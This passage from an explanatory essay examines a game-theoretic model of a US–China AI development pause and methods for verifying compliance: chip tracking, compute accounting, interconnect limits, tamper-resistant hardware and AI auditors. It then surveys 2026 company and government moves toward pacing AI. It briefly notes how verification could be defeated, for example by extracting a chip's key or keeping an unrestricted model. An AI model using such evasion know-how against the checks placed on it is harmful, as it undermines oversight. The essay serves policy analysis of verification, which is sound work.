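| B has as much computing power as A but is still six months behind | Never |

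Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's analysis, it cuts the chance of catastrophe during the pause from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, which makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less attractive by comparison. The critical window then falls to 5.44 months.

With cheaper monitoring, the figure of 31.8 months marks when Gan's game stops applying, not when cooperation breaks down. From then on, the rest of the 36-month pause is shorter than the time B needs to catch up, so A would restart on schedule before B could overtake it. Halving the cost of monitoring therefore keeps cooperation possible for as long as the model applies. Lowering that cost is the clearest way for a limited AI system to help, since it could read records and check images. An agreement that also limited new chips should help too, although Gan treats the growth of computing power as given.

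### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost to illustrate the argument, and says there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and control. Several other inputs, including B's lag and its catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The date of 18.9 months therefore applies to one invented case and is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

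The dates change greatly with the assumed danger, which has to be high enough to make a pause attractive but low enough that A would still retaliate. The AI Futures Project's scenario is much more dangerous than the payoff table, and in Gan's simulation of it a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, A would rather stay behind than restart, and because B knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter B. A's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. If a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, A would restart at once, but the pause is worth so little that both would cooperate only until month 0.1.

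The monitoring cost covers money and staff but leaves out the harm a state suffers when inspectors learn its secrets (the transparency-security trade-off). In Gan's example, cooperation is impossible even at the start if the cost per unit of monitoring rises from 27 to more than 47. Exposed secrets would therefore rule out the pause if they did about three-quarters as much harm as the inspections cost.

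Gan also assumes that every finding is true and that both sides see it. If some findings were false alarms, A might restart because of an innocent mistake and end an agreement that B was keeping. Even when all the conditions hold, the countries could still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

To gain from its secret advance, B must also be able to use a temporary lead, perhaps for a cyberattack or to force concessions. In the example, B overtakes A's paused systems, but A still reaches the most advanced level first if it restarts after the full 36 months.

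### Finding the chips and checking their work

Gan's monitoring rate is a single number, which inspectors would have to achieve in practice by checking real chips and data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, survey ways to do this when the cheater may be a well-resourced government. They conclude that verification is probably feasible even if governments need it very soon, provided they allow enough access. But most of the methods they describe would take years to research and develop.

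| Task | What inspectors could use first | What engineers still have to build or prove |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Physical counts and security cameras | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Check what the chips are doing | Operators' records, and limits on connections between groups of chips | Data centres that both sides trust, and secure processors attached to the chips |
| Test a rival's AI model | Basic tests inside protected hardware | Hardware that can resist a state, and better tests of dangerous abilities |
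| Discover hidden violations | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | An AI auditor that both sides trust |

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Servers around the world could also establish a chip's rough location by sending it signed messages and timing its answers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answered within 10 milliseconds could be at most about 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else.

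Inspectors could ask a data centre's operator to account for how its chips' hours were used. A centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator proves that 6.8 million went to serving customers, 400,000 remain unexplained. That isn't enough for a forbidden training run that needs a million, but three such centres could combine their unexplained hours. Scher and Thiergart warn that training across many sites is improving, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small centres too.

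The operator's records could be false, so inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre both sides trust. If they check 5 per cent of the jobs at random, and B has disguised 40 pieces of forbidden training as ordinary work, they have about an 87 per cent chance of checking at least one of the 40. Assuming that a re-run exposes the disguise, this is well above the 32 per cent chance of being caught that deters B at the start of Gan's pause. Chips that the inspectors don't know about would be a much bigger problem.

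Limiting the connections between groups of chips also makes large training runs impractical, without anyone's code being read. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection can carry text to customers, but training across many groups requires them to exchange huge sets of corrections to the model. If a set takes up 200 gigabytes and the connection carries one megabyte a second, each exchange takes more than two days. Engineers could probably build such a limit with small changes to existing technology, though better compression would weaken it.

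A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), would use hardware to enforce the rules. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Inspectors could then compare the saved memory with the work the operator declared, without seeing the rest. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it on every relevant chip would take longer, and B's engineers would have plenty of time to attack the chips B holds.

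An AI auditor could do the work that requires judgement, such as evaluating a country's models. Scher and Thiergart say this depends on favourable developments in AI technology. The two sides would also need more than attestation to trust the auditor's judgement.

AI systems could also refuse to help with violations. If AI did much of a country's research, and its models followed an agreed rule against helping to break the treaty, a secret programme would lose much of its research capacity. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of work could probably make 2024 systems follow such a rule, but that this may be extremely difficult with more capable systems. A government that planned to cheat could keep an unrestricted model, so inspectors would have to check which models its researchers used.

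### What companies and governments have agreed

Much of the recent pressure for restraint has come from inside AI companies. The think tank IFP reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that the two governments could reach an agreement later.

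Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his plan is that independent evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on common limits, and their governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian states where feasible. Amodei acknowledged that it would be hard to verify whether those states complied.

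On 30 November he followed this with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, he suggested mandatory audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government could have the power to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than humans AI systems may become.

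UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller experiments. Gan's model helps explain why a company might accept a delay of this length on its own but want a law for a longer one. When rivals are equally advanced, one that continues takes the lead at once, leaving the others no time to respond. A law would also avoid the competition-law problems of a private agreement.

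As of early December, Congress had passed no such law. The companies have made voluntary promises under the accord they signed at the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These steps concern how companies supervise their models and don't limit the models' capabilities.

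David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of audits as large ones can. Congress could exempt small developers, but Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. An exemption based on computing power would also go out of date as training methods improved.

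Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point to the companies' incentives, since competition has driven much of the progress and Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly.

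In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, but they have not agreed to limit AI development. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what would count as an incident and who would answer the call. It also describes a researcher's concern that if one country's AI agents accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would struggle to prove that the attack wasn't deliberate. An AI auditor could help show that it was an accident by examining the developer's logs, if both governments trusted the auditor.

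Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A rule like this would be very hard to verify, because an outside observer can't tell from an attack whether a person approved it.

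CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump told other leaders at the summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

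American limits on chip sales would make a pause easier to enforce but may make China less willing to negotiate one. Gan's model implies that slowing the follower's research would lengthen the response window, and Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating chips in fewer countries means fewer governments have to take part. Anthropic argues that democracies should keep their lead in computing power. But China threatened countermeasures after the United States tightened its limits days before the Shenzhen summit.

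### Who would pay for a neutral aid?

Even a useful aid needs someone to pay for it. Suppose an AI mediator would add 10 to the value of a contract, split equally between two firms, while an AI delegate would just move 8 from the other firm to the one using it. A firm would pay up to 8 for the delegate but only up to 5 for the mediator, even though the delegate creates no value. Software companies therefore have more reason to build delegates, and Pactum's business with Walmart fits this pattern.

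If the mediator costs 6, neither firm will buy it alone, but both gain if they pay 3 each. Two firms can agree to this split in a contract. Sharing costs is harder when many parties benefit. Suppose a secure processor for AI chips costs $500 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of 50 countries. The total benefit is $1 billion, but no country would pay for it alone, and each would like the others to pay.

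The United States or China might value the processor enough to pay for all of it. The other would then worry about hidden weaknesses, much as developing countries distrusted a seabed mining model funded by the US government. A joint fund would be slower to set up, but it would give both sides a reason and a right to examine the design. The states that signed the nuclear test ban share the cost of its monitoring network, and they paid for most of it without knowing whether the treaty would ever enter into force.

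Governments face the same uncertainty with AI, because they have to develop verification technology before they know whether they will need it. If a government spends $500 million on verification and sees only a 5 per cent chance of an agreement, the agreement has to be worth more than $10 billion to justify the cost. A treaty that prevented a disaster could easily be worth that much, but if the talks never start, the official who asked for the money will have no agreement to justify the spending.

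Companies face fewer obstacles to adopting these aids than governments do. A large company may negotiate thousands of similar contracts a year, so it can try an aid on a few low-value ones, measure the savings and drop it if it fails. A court can also correct a serious mistake. A foreign ministry negotiates few treaties, each different from the last. If the aid leaks a secret or proposes a humiliating concession, the damage may be permanent, and the officials who chose to use it will get the blame.

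Scher and Thiergart point out that many of their methods would also work for a government supervising its own companies. If American regulators required secure records of training runs, chip makers and auditors would have paying customers for technology that a treaty could later use. But audited companies probably wouldn't have attacked the equipment with the resources of an intelligence agency, so before two governments relied on it, each would need to let its own engineers try to break it.
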